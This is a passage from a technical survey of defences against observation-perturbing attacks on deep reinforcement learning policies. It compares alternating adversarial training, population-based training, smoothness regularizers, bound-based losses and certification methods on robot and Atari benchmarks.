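2. Hold the adversary fixed and run the environment. At each step, the adversary receives the true state s and produces ŝ. The policy receives only ŝ and chooses an action a.
3. Store (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′) for each step and update the policy with PPO. The policy's value network also receives ŝ, not s.
4. Hold the policy fixed and collect a new batch in the same way. Store (s, Δ, −r, s′), where Δ is the perturbation, and update the adversary with PPO. The adversary's value network receives the true state.
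5. Return to step 2.

Zhang and colleagues found that updating the policy's networks with the true state s, which is available in a simulator during training, gave worse results than updating them with the attacked observation ŝ. The policy chose its action in response to ŝ, so an update computed from s would assign the credit or blame to an observation that the policy never received.

The policy in ATLA never observes the true state, unlike in robust adversarial reinforcement learning, so past observations can help it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained policies with an LSTM, a network that carries information from one time step to the next. The LSTM had 64 units, and training passed gradients back through at most 100 steps.

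Because the adversary also starts untrained, its first perturbations probably do little more harm than random noise, and it becomes stronger as the policy improves. This may prevent some of the early failures that fixed-rule attacks can cause. The policy still sometimes needed a larger entropy bonus, a reward for keeping its actions random, to explore enough.

In every experiment, the policy and the adversary alternated one update each, a ratio Zhang and colleagues did not tune. The adversary therefore adapts to a changing policy during training and is never a fully trained SA-RL attack on the current one.

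### What alternation, memory and smoothness each contributed

The 2021 experiments combined ATLA with an LSTM and with a smoothness regularizer, a training penalty on how much the policy's output can change within the perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies for each setting, ranked them by their lowest return under four simpler attacks and kept the median one. They then attacked that policy with SA-RL. Each table cell gives the clean return and the lowest return under any attack.

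| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| PPO with LSTM | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| PPO with regularizer | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| ATLA | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
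| ATLA with LSTM and regularizer | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

On Ant, alternating training alone raised the attacked return from −872 to 33. The robot no longer walked the wrong way, but it hardly moved forward. Adding memory brought the attacked return to 716, and adding the regularizer brought it to 3765. On Walker2d, by contrast, alternating training and memory each added more than 1000 to the attacked return, and the regularizer added almost nothing.

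Memory did little without an adversary in training, and on HalfCheetah it lowered the attacked return. This makes sense, because training without false readings doesn't teach a policy to check new readings against old ones. Combined with alternating training, memory raised both the attacked and the clean return on all four robots. The gain in clean return on Hopper, from 2559 to 3487, is especially useful because training the memoryless policy to guard against possibly false readings had apparently reduced its normal performance.

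Zhang and colleagues interpret the results using the two weaknesses described earlier. In their account, alternation and memory improve the policy's decisions when observations are unreliable, while the regularizer makes the network less sensitive to its input. The regularizer matters most in Ant because its 111 readings give an adversary many inputs to exploit.

But the results on Ant could also be due to a training adversary that was too weak for the policy to learn much from. SA-RL was a much weaker attack than PA-AD on this robot. The experiments do not test ATLA with the regularizer but without memory, so they do not show how much memory adds once the network is smooth.

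The regularizer was not a substitute for the adversary either. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues gradually increased its weight, but the return under attack never reached that of their ATLA policy. At the highest weight, the return without an attack dropped to 1436.

### Using PA-AD as the training adversary

Sun and colleagues kept the alternating scheme but replaced SA-RL with PA-AD. As before, the adversary receives the true state, while the policy receives only ŝ. The table compares the resulting method, PA-ATLA, with the version of ATLA that uses both an LSTM and the regularizer.

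| Robot | Training method | Clean | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | ATLA | 3291 | 2244 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3449 | 3002 | 1529 | 2521 |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3842 | 3239 | 3663 | 1224 |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4178 | 3966 | 3450 | 2248 |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6157 | 4806 | 5058 | 2576 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6289 | 5226 | 4872 | 3840 |
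| Ant | ATLA | 5359 | 4136 | 3765 | 220 |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5469 | 4124 | 3694 | 2986 |

On every robot, each policy outperformed the other against the type of adversary it had trained with. Sun and colleagues conclude that policies adapt to the attacker used in training. But ATLA leads by at most 243 points under SA-RL, while PA-ATLA leads by at least 1024 under PA-AD. Training with the stronger adversary thus gives protection that carries over better to other attacks.

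Retraining against PA-AD still does not give complete protection. The PA-ATLA hopper policy earned a reward of 2521 under PA-AD but only 1529 under SA-RL, even though SA-RL is the weaker attack on an unprotected hopper. The policy had learned to withstand PA-AD in particular, and the most damaging of these attacks was SA-RL, which was not used in its training.

PA-AD also makes alternating training feasible on images, where SA-RL had learned almost nothing useful. In BankHeist, PA-ATLA raised the score under PA-AD attack from 436 to 862 with ε = 1/255, and from 284 to 757 with ε = 3/255. The smoothness regularizer alone reached 836 and 644. The 26-point difference at the smaller budget is well within the variation between episodes.

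### Why alternating training need not converge

A small game shows what can go wrong. A robot starts each episode at the left or right end of a corridor, with equal probability, and earns a reward of 1 if its single step takes it towards the middle. The adversary can report either end to the policy, regardless of where the robot is. Suppose the policy initially acts as if the report is true and the adversary initially reports the correct end, so the return is 1.

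The adversary's best response is to swap the reports, which reduces the return to 0. The policy's best response is then to do the opposite of what the report suggests, which restores the return to 1. The adversary goes back to honest reports, the policy goes back to trusting them, and the cycle repeats. The developer records a perfect return after every policy update, yet each new policy earns 0 against the next adversary. A policy that ignores the report and flips a coin would earn 0.5 on average, whether or not the adversary swaps the reports.

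Smaller updates do not solve the problem. Let p be the probability that the policy trusts the report and q the probability that the report is honest. The expected return is

J = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Its derivative with respect to p is 2q − 1, so the policy raises p whenever q is above one half. The adversary lowers q whenever p is above one half. If p and q start close to one half and the policy and adversary alternate small gradient steps, p and q circle the equilibrium p = q = ½ without ever getting closer.

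Forgetting is a further problem with neural networks. As a policy learns to counter the current adversary, it overwrites some of the weights it used to counter earlier ones, and ATLA's training data does not test whether the old defences still work. The adversary can also forget an attack that the policy once learned to resist. That attack then disappears from training, and the policy may become vulnerable to it again.

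Zhang and colleagues report that ATLA reliably converged in all four of their tasks. Their tests of intermediate policies under Robust Sarsa show an upward trend, but not a steady one:

| Share of training completed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, clean | 3440 | 1161 | 3013 | 3569 | 3291 |
| Hopper, attacked | 716 | 631 | 1089 | 3181 | 2244 |
| Walker2d, attacked | 882 | 1744 | 739 | 2550 | 3239 |
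| Ant, attacked | 216 | 1903 | 3040 | 3040 | 4136 |

On Hopper, the policy's return under attack fell by almost a third over the last fifth of training. These dips show that the last policy is not necessarily the most robust one, but they don't prove that the training was cycling, because ordinary reinforcement learning is also unsteady.

*Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Turbines in a wind farm can steer their wakes away from each other to produce more power, and the adversaries falsify the controller's sensor data. After training, every controller was tested against every adversary from the same training process. Under the alternating scheme, which the paper calls "Arms Race", the adversaries consistently beat the controllers, and few controllers did well against a broad range of adversaries. Later adversaries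 were also less effective than the first one against an expert controller, which the paper attributes to catastrophic forgetting. It concludes that training had not converged and probably never would. The strongest adversaries came from a different scheme, self-play.

### Training against a population of adversaries

A policy is less likely to forget how to handle old adversaries if training continues to include them. Vinitsky and colleagues trained several force adversaries at once. In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) store every policy and adversary that training produces. They also consider temporally coupled perturbations, which most earlier work had ignored.

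With the usual budget, a reading can be too high by ε at one step and too low by ε at the next. Real disturbances are often more persistent. A wind from the south-east is likely to blow from the south-east a moment later as well. Liang and colleagues therefore add a second limit. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, a temporally coupled adversary must satisfy both

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

In most experiments ε̄ is ε/5, so an adversary needs at least ten steps to change a reading's error from +ε to −ε. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

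The ordinary budget already permits every temporally coupled attack, so these attacks cannot make the true worst case worse. In practice, they can still expose weaknesses that other attacks miss. The extra limit narrows the adversary's search, and a steady push in one direction may be harder to balance than alternating errors. Liang and colleagues found that robots trained with WocaR-RL, a defence from 2022, stayed upright under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under temporally coupled ones, so the earlier tests had not found these policies' worst case.

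Their method, GRAD, adapts an algorithm called policy space response oracles. It runs as follows:

1. Start with a small set of policies and a small set of adversaries.
2. Run every policy against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which one side picks a policy and the other an adversary. Compute a Nash equilibrium of this game, which assigns a probability to each policy and each adversary.
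4. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and add it to the set.
5. Train a new adversary against policies drawn with these probabilities, and add it to the set.
6. Complete the table, compute a new equilibrium and return to step 4.

In the corridor game, the two sets would soon contain the trusting and contrary policies and the honest and swapping adversaries. The equilibrium gives each policy and each adversary a probability of one half. Drawing one of the two policies at random for each episode guarantees an expected return of 0.5. Alternating training finds the same two policies but always discards one.

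Liang and colleagues state that GRAD converges to an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and the agent has a finite number of actions. The result does not cover their experiments because the robots have continuous torques. It also requires good best responses in steps 4 and 5, but PPO can get stuck before finding them. Even when the conditions hold, convergence may take a very long time because, in the worst case, the algorithm has to add every possible strategy before it stops.

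GRAD was tested on five MuJoCo robots, with new adversaries trained from scratch against each finished policy, and the reported results are medians of ten training runs. It was more robust overall than earlier methods under ordinary and temporally coupled attacks. The comparison also included perturbed actions and changes in the environment. Testing against new adversaries gives better evidence of robustness than testing against the training population, but that evidence still depends on how well the new adversaries were trained.

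### Training against a frozen attack source

Another way to stop the adversary and the policy from continually adapting to each other is to keep the source of the attacks fixed. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) does this for four robots that must reach their goals on an 8 × 8 grid without colliding. All four use the same PPO policy, and each observes only the 5 × 5 cells around it, with obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal. One wrong move can block a neighbour and hold up the whole team.

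The method starts from a finished policy and keeps a frozen copy of it. It then continues training the original:

1. Collect episodes with accurate observations.
2. In each training batch, replace about 30 percent of the observations with perturbed ones. FGSM or PGD computes the perturbations from the gradients of the frozen copy.
3. Update the policy with PPO on the mixed batch, with two added penalties. One penalizes changes in the action probabilities under the worst perturbation that PGD can find, and the other penalizes changes under random noise.
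4. Every few rounds, test the policy under attack, and keep the version with the best attacked score.

This arrangement avoids the main causes of the collapse on Hopper. The policy can already do its task when the attacks begin, and the attacks never influence which states it visits during data collection. However, the policy gets no practice recovering from situations that an attack has led it into.

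In early experiments, the attacks came from the current policy, and the entropy of its actions fell below 0.2 nats within a few iterations. The maximum for five actions is 1.61 nats, so the policy had become almost deterministic and had nearly stopped exploring. Ahmed therefore chose a frozen policy as the source of the attacks. The worst-case penalty still depends on the current policy, so training is not limited to attacks on the frozen one.

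With the unprotected policy, 95.8 percent of robots reached their goals without an attack, and 2.5 percent did in the worst of 21 test settings. After retraining, the figures were 96.7 and 59.2 percent. A further round of training rewarded the policy for keeping the same preferred action under random noise. This raised the worst result to 77.5 percent, averaged over three runs, with 95.0 percent reaching their goals without an attack.

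The gain was much smaller in a separate test with PGD from five random starting points. At ε = 0.20, success rose from 72.5 percent to 79.2 percent after the first round and 82.5 percent after the second. At ε = 0.30, it rose from 42.5 percent to 68.3 and then 75.8 percent. PGD is a more thorough search than one-step FGSM, yet at ε = 0.20 the unprotected policy succeeded 72.5 percent of the time under PGD and only 2.5 percent under FGSM, so PGD evidently was not finding the most harmful perturbations. Ahmed did not test a learned adversary, and no experiment separates the effect of the frozen source from that of the two penalties.

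### Samples and training time

Alternating training needs a second batch of experience in every cycle because the adversary must also learn. Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO, and trained both for 10 million on Ant. They found that training ordinary PPO for longer slightly improved its clean return but not its return under strong attacks, so the extra steps alone do not explain ATLA's advantage under those attacks.

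PA-ATLA makes better use of a limited number of training steps than ATLA does. When Sun and colleagues reduced training on Ant to 5 million steps, PA-ATLA had a return of 2403 under PA-AD, while ATLA's fell to −18. Shorter training still lowered PA-ATLA's return on Hopper, where it was 1024 under PA-AD after 2 million steps and 2521 after 5 million.

On one consumer graphics card, training a full SA-RL attack on a finished policy took 1.92 hours for Walker2d and 4.88 hours for Ant, while PA-AD took 1.46 and 3.76 hours. ATLA is practical only because it does not train a new adversary from scratch in every cycle. It instead relies on one adversary with well-chosen settings, which can be rare. Of 216 configurations of SA-RL that Sun and colleagues tried on Walker2d, only one reduced the return to between 1000 and 2000, and most left it above 4000. A tester can train 200 adversaries and report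 the strongest, but a developer who runs ATLA with a poorly chosen adversary may train the policy against perturbations that are little more harmful than noise.

Population training takes more compute because it adds a new policy and a new adversary in each round, and both must be trained. If every adversary took as long as a full PA-AD attack on Ant, training the adversaries alone would take almost 38 hours over ten rounds. The table of returns also grows with each round. Going from ten policies and ten adversaries to eleven of each adds 21 pairings, and each pairing needs enough episodes for a reliable average.

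## Training on computed bounds instead of generated attacks

Training an adversary requires extra samples, and the policy learns to resist only the perturbations the adversary finds. A developer can instead calculate how far the policy's output can move within the perturbation set and train the network to keep that movement small or harmless. Most of these methods use experience collected with accurate observations, so attacks cannot block exploration as they did in the early experiments on Hopper.

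### From a bound on lost value to a penalty

The approach goes back to Theorem 5 of Zhang and colleagues (2020). Let V(s) be a policy's value with accurate observations and W(s) its value under the strongest adversary. Then

max over s of [ V(s) − W(s) ] ≤ α · max over s, and over ŝ in B(s), of D( π(· | s), π(· | ŝ) )

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The factor α is

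α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

The proof treats the attacked policy π(a | ν(s)) as a second policy and applies a known bound on the difference in value between two policies. In the bracket, the 1 accounts for worse actions at the current step, and γ/(1 − γ)² accounts for the worse states those actions lead to.

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 2(1 + 9900) = 19,802. If no perturbation changes the action distribution by more than 0.01, the theorem limits the loss to about 198. But the value of a state lies between 0 and 100, so no policy could lose more than 100 even without the theorem.

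A more careful count gives a smaller figure. Suppose that at each step the attacked policy has a chance of at most d of taking a different action from the one it would have taken on an accurate observation. If the first such difference costs all later reward, the expected loss is at most

d / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d)) ]

For d = 0.01 this is about 50. A policy can lose that much in a task where a single wrong action ends all reward, so a one percent change per step can cause a substantial loss over a long episode.

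Theorem 5 is still useful as a motivation for training. Reducing the largest change in the action distribution reduces the bound, which suggests adding that change to the training loss as a penalty. For PPO, whose actions follow a Gaussian distribution, the KL divergence is easier to compute than D and limits it through Pinsker's inequality, D ≤ √(KL/2). If the covariance matrix Σ does not depend on the state, the KL divergence is half the expression that the MAD attack maximizes. The smoothness regularizer is therefore

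½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

For a single torque with a standard deviation of 0.5, shifting the mean by 0.1 adds 0.02 to this sum, and shifting it by 0.2 adds 0.08. Pinsker's inequality limits D to 0.1 for the smaller shift, which would give a possible loss of 1980 under Theorem 5. In practice, the penalty works far outside the range where the theorem is informative.

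The sum runs over the states in the training batch, whereas the theorem requires the maximum over all states. This matters because an attacked hopper may lean at angles that never occur in ordinary training, and the penalty does not apply to those states.

A DQN policy is deterministic, so D is 0 if the preferred action a* stays the same and 1 if it changes. Such a jump gives training no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues replace it with

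Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

The difference in square brackets is negative when a* has the larger Q-value. Training widens the gap until the Q-value of a* is larger by at least the small constant c everywhere in B(s). The state then contributes no gradient.

The resulting methods, SA-PPO and SA-DQN, add the penalty to the ordinary loss with a weight κ. Both have to maximize over B(s) for every state in the batch. One option is a gradient search such as PGD, which may miss the worst observation and so underestimate the penalty. The other is to compute an upper bound on the maximum. If training makes this bound small, the true maximum must be small too.

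### Interval bounds and convex relaxation

The simplest way to get such a bound is to track ranges of values through the network. A weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower limits and inputs with negative weights are at their upper limits. In the earlier example of a policy that chooses between braking and steering, the preference for braking was 0.25 and the weights were 2, −1 and 0.5. Under a budget of ε, the preference therefore ranges from 0.25 − 3.5ε to 0.25 + 3.5ε. This range is exact because each endpoint is reached by some permitted observation.

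With hidden units, the computed range is usually too wide. Suppose the input x varies between −0.1 and 0.1, two identical units both compute max(0, 1 + x), and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0. But each unit ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, and interval bounds treat the units as independent, so they put the output between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This range contains the true output, but it is too wide because it allows x to be −0.1 in one unit and 0.1 in the other. A large network has many units that partly cancel, and the excess width can grow with each layer.

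Convex relaxation reduces the excess by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of with two numbers. In this example, 1 + x is always positive, so both units equal 1 + x exactly and their difference is 0. If both units instead compute max(0, x), their graph bends at x = 0, which is within the input range, and the relaxation replaces the graph with the region between two straight lines, such as 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.05. The true difference is still 0, but the relaxation bounds it by [−0.05, 0.05], while interval bounds would give [−0.1, 0.1].

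Interval bounds add about twice the computation of an ordinary pass through the network, while the tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower. Zhang and colleagues combined interval bounds with a linear relaxation computed backwards from the output, which can be as little as three times slower than an ordinary pass. They avoided pure interval bounds because other researchers had found training with them unstable. Loose bounds also distort the penalty, since training can reduce it by making the network easier to bound as well as by making it smoother.

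### Results of the smoothness regularizer in 2020

Each cell below gives the clean return and then the lowest return under attack. The search used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for the robots and PGD for Pong.

| Task | ε | Ordinary training | Regularizer with search | Regularizer with bounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 / 734 | 3523 / 1403 | 3704 / 1224 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 / 884 | 6624 / 6074 | 6401 / 4690 |
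| Pong | 1/255 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 | 21 / 21 |

The regularizer raised the Pong policy's score under attack from the worst possible to the best. On Humanoid, it also raised the clean return by more than 1000. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a robustness penalty can help ordinary learning when observations are large, as they are on Humanoid. They trained ordinary and regularized policies at least 15 times each, and most of the regularized ones did better under attack, so the gains did not come from one lucky training run.

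The protection was weaker on Hopper, and these tests did not use the strongest possible attacks. Robust Sarsa trains a critic to guide its search, but none of the attacks trained a second policy to choose the perturbations. SA-RL, which does train one, came out a year later and reduced a regularized Hopper policy's return to 1076.

Training with the search did better under attack than training with the bounds on both robots, which is surprising because only the bounds limit the true maximum. The search was also weaker than intended. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports an error in the original code that made the search's random noise too small early in training, when the budget is still close to zero. Without enough noise, the search hardly leaves the true state, where the gradient is zero. Later projects built on the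 same code inherited the error.

Andam and colleagues also compared estimates of the penalty during training. Convex relaxation gave far higher values than ten steps of the search, and the true value lies between the two. A single step of power iteration gave a better estimate than the ten-step search. This step starts in a random direction, then moves to the edge of the budget along the sign of the gradient.

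### RADIAL: bounding the training loss

The smoothness regularizer penalizes every change in the action, including harmless ones. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues published in 2021, takes into account whether an action was good or bad. The PPO version works as follows:

1. Run the policy on accurate observations and compute the advantage Â of each recorded action as usual.
2. For each recorded state, compute lower and upper bounds on the policy's mean action over B(s).
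3. If Â is positive, choose the mean within these bounds that makes the recorded action least likely. Otherwise, choose the mean that makes it most likely.
4. Divide the resulting probability by the action's probability under the old policy, and use this ratio in place of ρ in PPO's objective.
5. Add the resulting loss to the ordinary PPO loss and update the policy.

Suppose the policy's mean torque is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the bounds on its mean are 0.1 and 0.4, and the recorded torque is 0.3. If the recorded torque has a positive advantage, the worst mean is 0.1, the value within the bounds farthest from 0.3, and the ratio is about 0.94. If the advantage is negative, the worst mean is 0.3 itself, and the ratio is about 1.02.

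PPO's loss never falls when a good action becomes less likely or a bad one more likely. The loss from step 4 is therefore at least as high as the ordinary loss under any permitted perturbation of the recorded states. Reducing the step 4 loss protects the good actions first, which the smoothness regularizer does not do.

But the guarantee covers the loss on one batch, not the return. The advantages come from episodes with accurate observations, so, like the ordinary Q in the corridor example, they don't account for later perturbations.

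### WocaR-RL: learning a worst-case value

WocaR-RL, from Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), deals with later perturbations by training a second critic, Q_wc, for the worst case. For each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′), training moves Q_wc(s, a) towards the target

r + γ · min over â in A(s′) of Q_wc(s′, â)

where A(s′) is the set of actions that an adversary could trigger in s′. Training runs as follows:

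1. Collect ordinary experience without an adversary.
2. Use bounds on the policy's output to compute A(s′) for each next state.
3. Search A(s′) for the action with the lowest Q_wc, using 50 steps of projected gradient descent, and update the critic.
4. Update the policy with PPO, with an extra term that favours actions with a high Q_wc.
5. Apply the smoothness regularizer, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.

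The target has the same structure as the worst-case Bellman equation for W. In the corridor example, the critic should learn that turning to the staircase is worth −9.5 rather than 0.5, because A contains the action that leads to a fall. Training does not need an adversary to discover this by trial and error.

The critic, however, can only learn how much a fall reduces the return if the data contains falls or if it extrapolates correctly. The policy acts on accurate observations while collecting data and may never take the harmful action. If it never does, the minimization relies on the critic's estimate for an action absent from the data, a weakness shared by the older critic attack.

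The set A(s′) causes a smaller error. Bounds on three torques form a box that may contain combinations no single false observation could produce, so an exact critic would be somewhat too pessimistic. The box shrinks as the policy becomes smoother, unlike the fixed action budget that Nie and colleagues used for their Q_adv.

The weight in step 5 is the ordinary value V(s) minus the lowest Q_wc(s, a) over all actions. It should be large for a hopper about to land and small for one high in the air, where a wrong torque is easier to correct. According to Andam and colleagues, the original code left these weights out and computed the bounds in step 2 with a budget of 0.01 in every environment, regardless of the test budget. Earlier results for WocaR-RL therefore do not measure the full method's performance.

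### Adversarial counterfactual error

In 2025, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham proposed minimizing adversarial counterfactual error, the difference between the returns that the same policy earns with accurate observations and under attack. A policy can have a low error because its actions hardly change under attack or because the changes are harmless, so the method does not require smoothness where smoothness does not affect the return.

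A difference in return is harder to compute than a difference in action, so the method trains two additional networks, one that estimates the error and one that predicts the reward for taking an action in states close to the observed one. The second is necessary because a false observation could come from any of those states, and ordinary experience contains a reward only for the true one. Errors in either network affect the policy's training. Andam and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because, in their tests, it had not converged after 2 million steps, the training length they used for every method.

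### Advis: reweighting ordinary episodes

Advis (adversarial importance sampling), which Andam and colleagues introduced in September 2026, aims to estimate the worst-case return without another network. It relies on importance sampling, a way to estimate one policy's return from episodes collected with another. If an action is half as likely under the new policy as under the old one, an episode containing it counts half as much. The method runs as follows:

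1. Run the policy for several complete episodes on accurate observations.
2. Bound the policy's output at every recorded state.
3. Use RADIAL's rule to compute a worst-case probability π_wc(a | s) for every recorded action.
4. Multiply the ratios along each episode to get its weight up to step t:

   wₜ = Πₖ₌₀ᵗ π_wc(aₖ | sₖ) / π_old(aₖ | sₖ)

5. Estimate the worst-case return J_wc as the average of the episodes' returns, each multiplied by its final weight.
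6. Add a penalty based on J_wc to the PPO loss and update the policy.

The penalty can be −J_wc, the squared difference between the clean return and J_wc, or only the amount by which J_wc falls short of the clean return. None of the three was best on every robot.

The product of ratios extends Advis beyond single steps, but it also makes the estimate unstable. With the numbers from the RADIAL example, 100 good actions in a row reduce an episode's weight to about 0.002, while 100 bad ones raise it to about 7, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

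Andam and colleagues reduce the problem in several ways. They increase the budget slowly, from zero to its full size after three quarters of the training. They also compute weights over short windows of an episode, and let each reward depend only on the actions that came before it. The version with the lowest variance divides the weights at each time step by their sum:

J_wc = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ ( wₜⁱ / Σⱼ wₜʲ ) rₜⁱ

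where i and j number the episodes. Short windows come at a price, because the estimate then misses damage that takes longer than a window to appear. An optional setting carries the weights over from one window to the next.

The paper describes its estimators as unbiased or consistent, but those properties require π_wc to be a probability distribution. RADIAL's rule chooses a different mean for each recorded action, so the probabilities of all possible actions need not add up to 1. For example, suppose actions within one standard deviation of the mean are good, all others are bad, and a perturbation can shift the mean by up to 0.2 standard deviations either way. The worst-case probabilities then add up to about 1.035. Over 100 steps, this inflates the weights by a factor of about 31 on average. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes part of the error.

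J_wc can also be higher or lower than the return under the strongest adversary. The rule uses ordinary advantages to decide which actions are bad, and these assume accurate observations later on. Advis therefore follows the consequences of a short-sighted attack over many steps. This attack may do less damage than the strongest one, so J_wc can be too high. It can also be too low, because the bounds may exaggerate the attack's strength.

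Despite these weaknesses in the theory, Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three robots when Andam and colleagues tested it and five other methods against 2,328 learned attackers per policy.

### Samples, networks and training time

The table compares these methods with alternating training. The last column gives the training time on HalfCheetah divided by the time for ordinary PPO, as measured by Andam and colleagues. All policies had two hidden layers of 64 units and trained for 2 million steps.

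| Method | Extra samples | Extra networks | Effects over many steps | Relative time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothness regularizer | no | none | no | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | no | none | no | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | no | worst-case critic | yes | 2.1 |
| Adversarial counterfactual error | no | two | yes | not measured |
| Advis | no | none | yes | 1.4 |
| ATLA | yes | adversary's policy and value networks | yes | 2.1 |
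| PA-ATLA | yes | adversary's policy and value networks | yes | 3.9 |

The figure of 1.4 is for a version of Advis with a batch size close to that of the other methods. The standard version took 0.7 times as long as PPO, but it ran five copies of the environment in parallel, while the other methods ran two.

Computed bounds saved little training time on HalfCheetah. ATLA took about as long as WocaR-RL and only slightly longer than the smoothness regularizer, because the environment is fast to simulate and the networks are small. Avoiding extra samples matters more when the environment is slow or the data comes from a real robot.

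### Certificates for single actions

Developers can also use bounds to certify a finished policy's actions. For a DQN policy, the developer computes an upper bound on Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) over B(s) for every action a other than a*. If all these bounds are below zero, no perturbation within the budget can change the action in state s. A test can't guarantee this because it covers only the attacks tried.

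Zhang and colleagues computed certificates for SA-DQN policies trained with convex relaxation at ε = 1/255:

| Game | Clean | Under PGD | Actions certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1235 | 1232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 47.5% |

The RoadRunner policy's score did not fall under PGD attack, but the bounds certified fewer than half of its actions. For policies trained with PGD instead of bounds, they certified no actions, even in Pong, where the PGD-trained policy also kept its perfect score under attack. A missing certificate may therefore mean only that the bounds are loose. Training on the bounds tightens them, which is the main reason to train on bounds rather than on attacks found by search if a developer wants certificates.

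Continuous torques nearly always change a little when the observation changes, so the certificate for PPO or DDPG bounds how much they can change. On five MuJoCo tasks, the bounds for regularized DDPG policies were a few times smaller than those for unprotected policies.

Certificates can also guide the choice of action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes CARRL, a 2020 method that does this for an existing Q-network. CARRL computes a lower bound on each action's Q-value over all states close to the observation, then takes the action with the highest lower bound. If braking is worth between 5 and 6 and steering between 2 and 10, the agent brakes. However, the bound applies to the network's estimates of the Q-values, which may be wrong.

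### Certificates for returns

If the certificate covers every action in an episode, the adversary cannot change any of them, so the return is guaranteed too. Zhang and colleagues proved this for their Pong policy, but only for the starting conditions they tested. Other random starts produce different screens, and there are too many to check.

Gaps in the certificates quickly make such proofs impractical. If n steps lack a certificate and each has m possible actions, up to mⁿ different episodes could follow. (The paper prints this as nᵐ.) At BankHeist's rate, 16 of 1000 decisions in an episode would be uncertified, and two possible actions at each would allow 65,536 different episodes. At RoadRunner's rate, the number would be about 10¹⁵⁸. For robots, a proof would also have to show how a limited change in torque affects movement and reward, which Zhang and colleagues consider too hard for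 all but the simplest environments.

Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by changing the policy. Before each decision, the agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation. A small perturbation then only shifts the centre of the noise, so the distributions with and without the perturbation overlap. The calculation of the bound uses this overlap and treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks of any size. The guarantee applies only to the policy with the noise, which may perform worse than the original.

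Kumar and colleagues applied the method to returns in 2021. If the smoothed policy reaches its goal with probability p without an attack, its probability under attack is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, the guarantee is 78 percent for ε = 0.1, 61 percent for ε = 0.2 and only 4 percent for ε = 0.6.

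Here ε limits the total L₂ norm of all perturbations in the episode, whereas in most attacks on robots the budget resets at every step. On Hopper, an adversary that uses its full budget of 0.075 on all 11 readings for 1000 steps reaches a total L₂ norm of about 7.9. A certificate for a total of 1 would cover such an attack only if the adversary's budget were below 0.01 per reading.

CROP, a framework that Wu and colleagues published in 2022, uses smoothing to certify single actions as well. It averages the Q-values over the noise and rescales them to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action then has the value q₁ and the second-best q₂, no perturbation with an L₂ norm below

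(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

can change the choice. For q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.055. For returns, CROP offers a statistical bound from sampled episodes and a search through the possible changes of action. ReCePS, from Mu and colleagues (2024), bounds the expected return directly and also handles other norms.

All these methods certify an average return or a probability. Li and colleagues extended ReCePS to a measure that also penalizes variation:

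(1/β) log E[ exp(β · return) ], with β < 0

For small β, this is roughly the average return plus β/2 times the variance. At β = −0.6, a policy that always earns 1 scores 1, while one that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability scores about 0.72.

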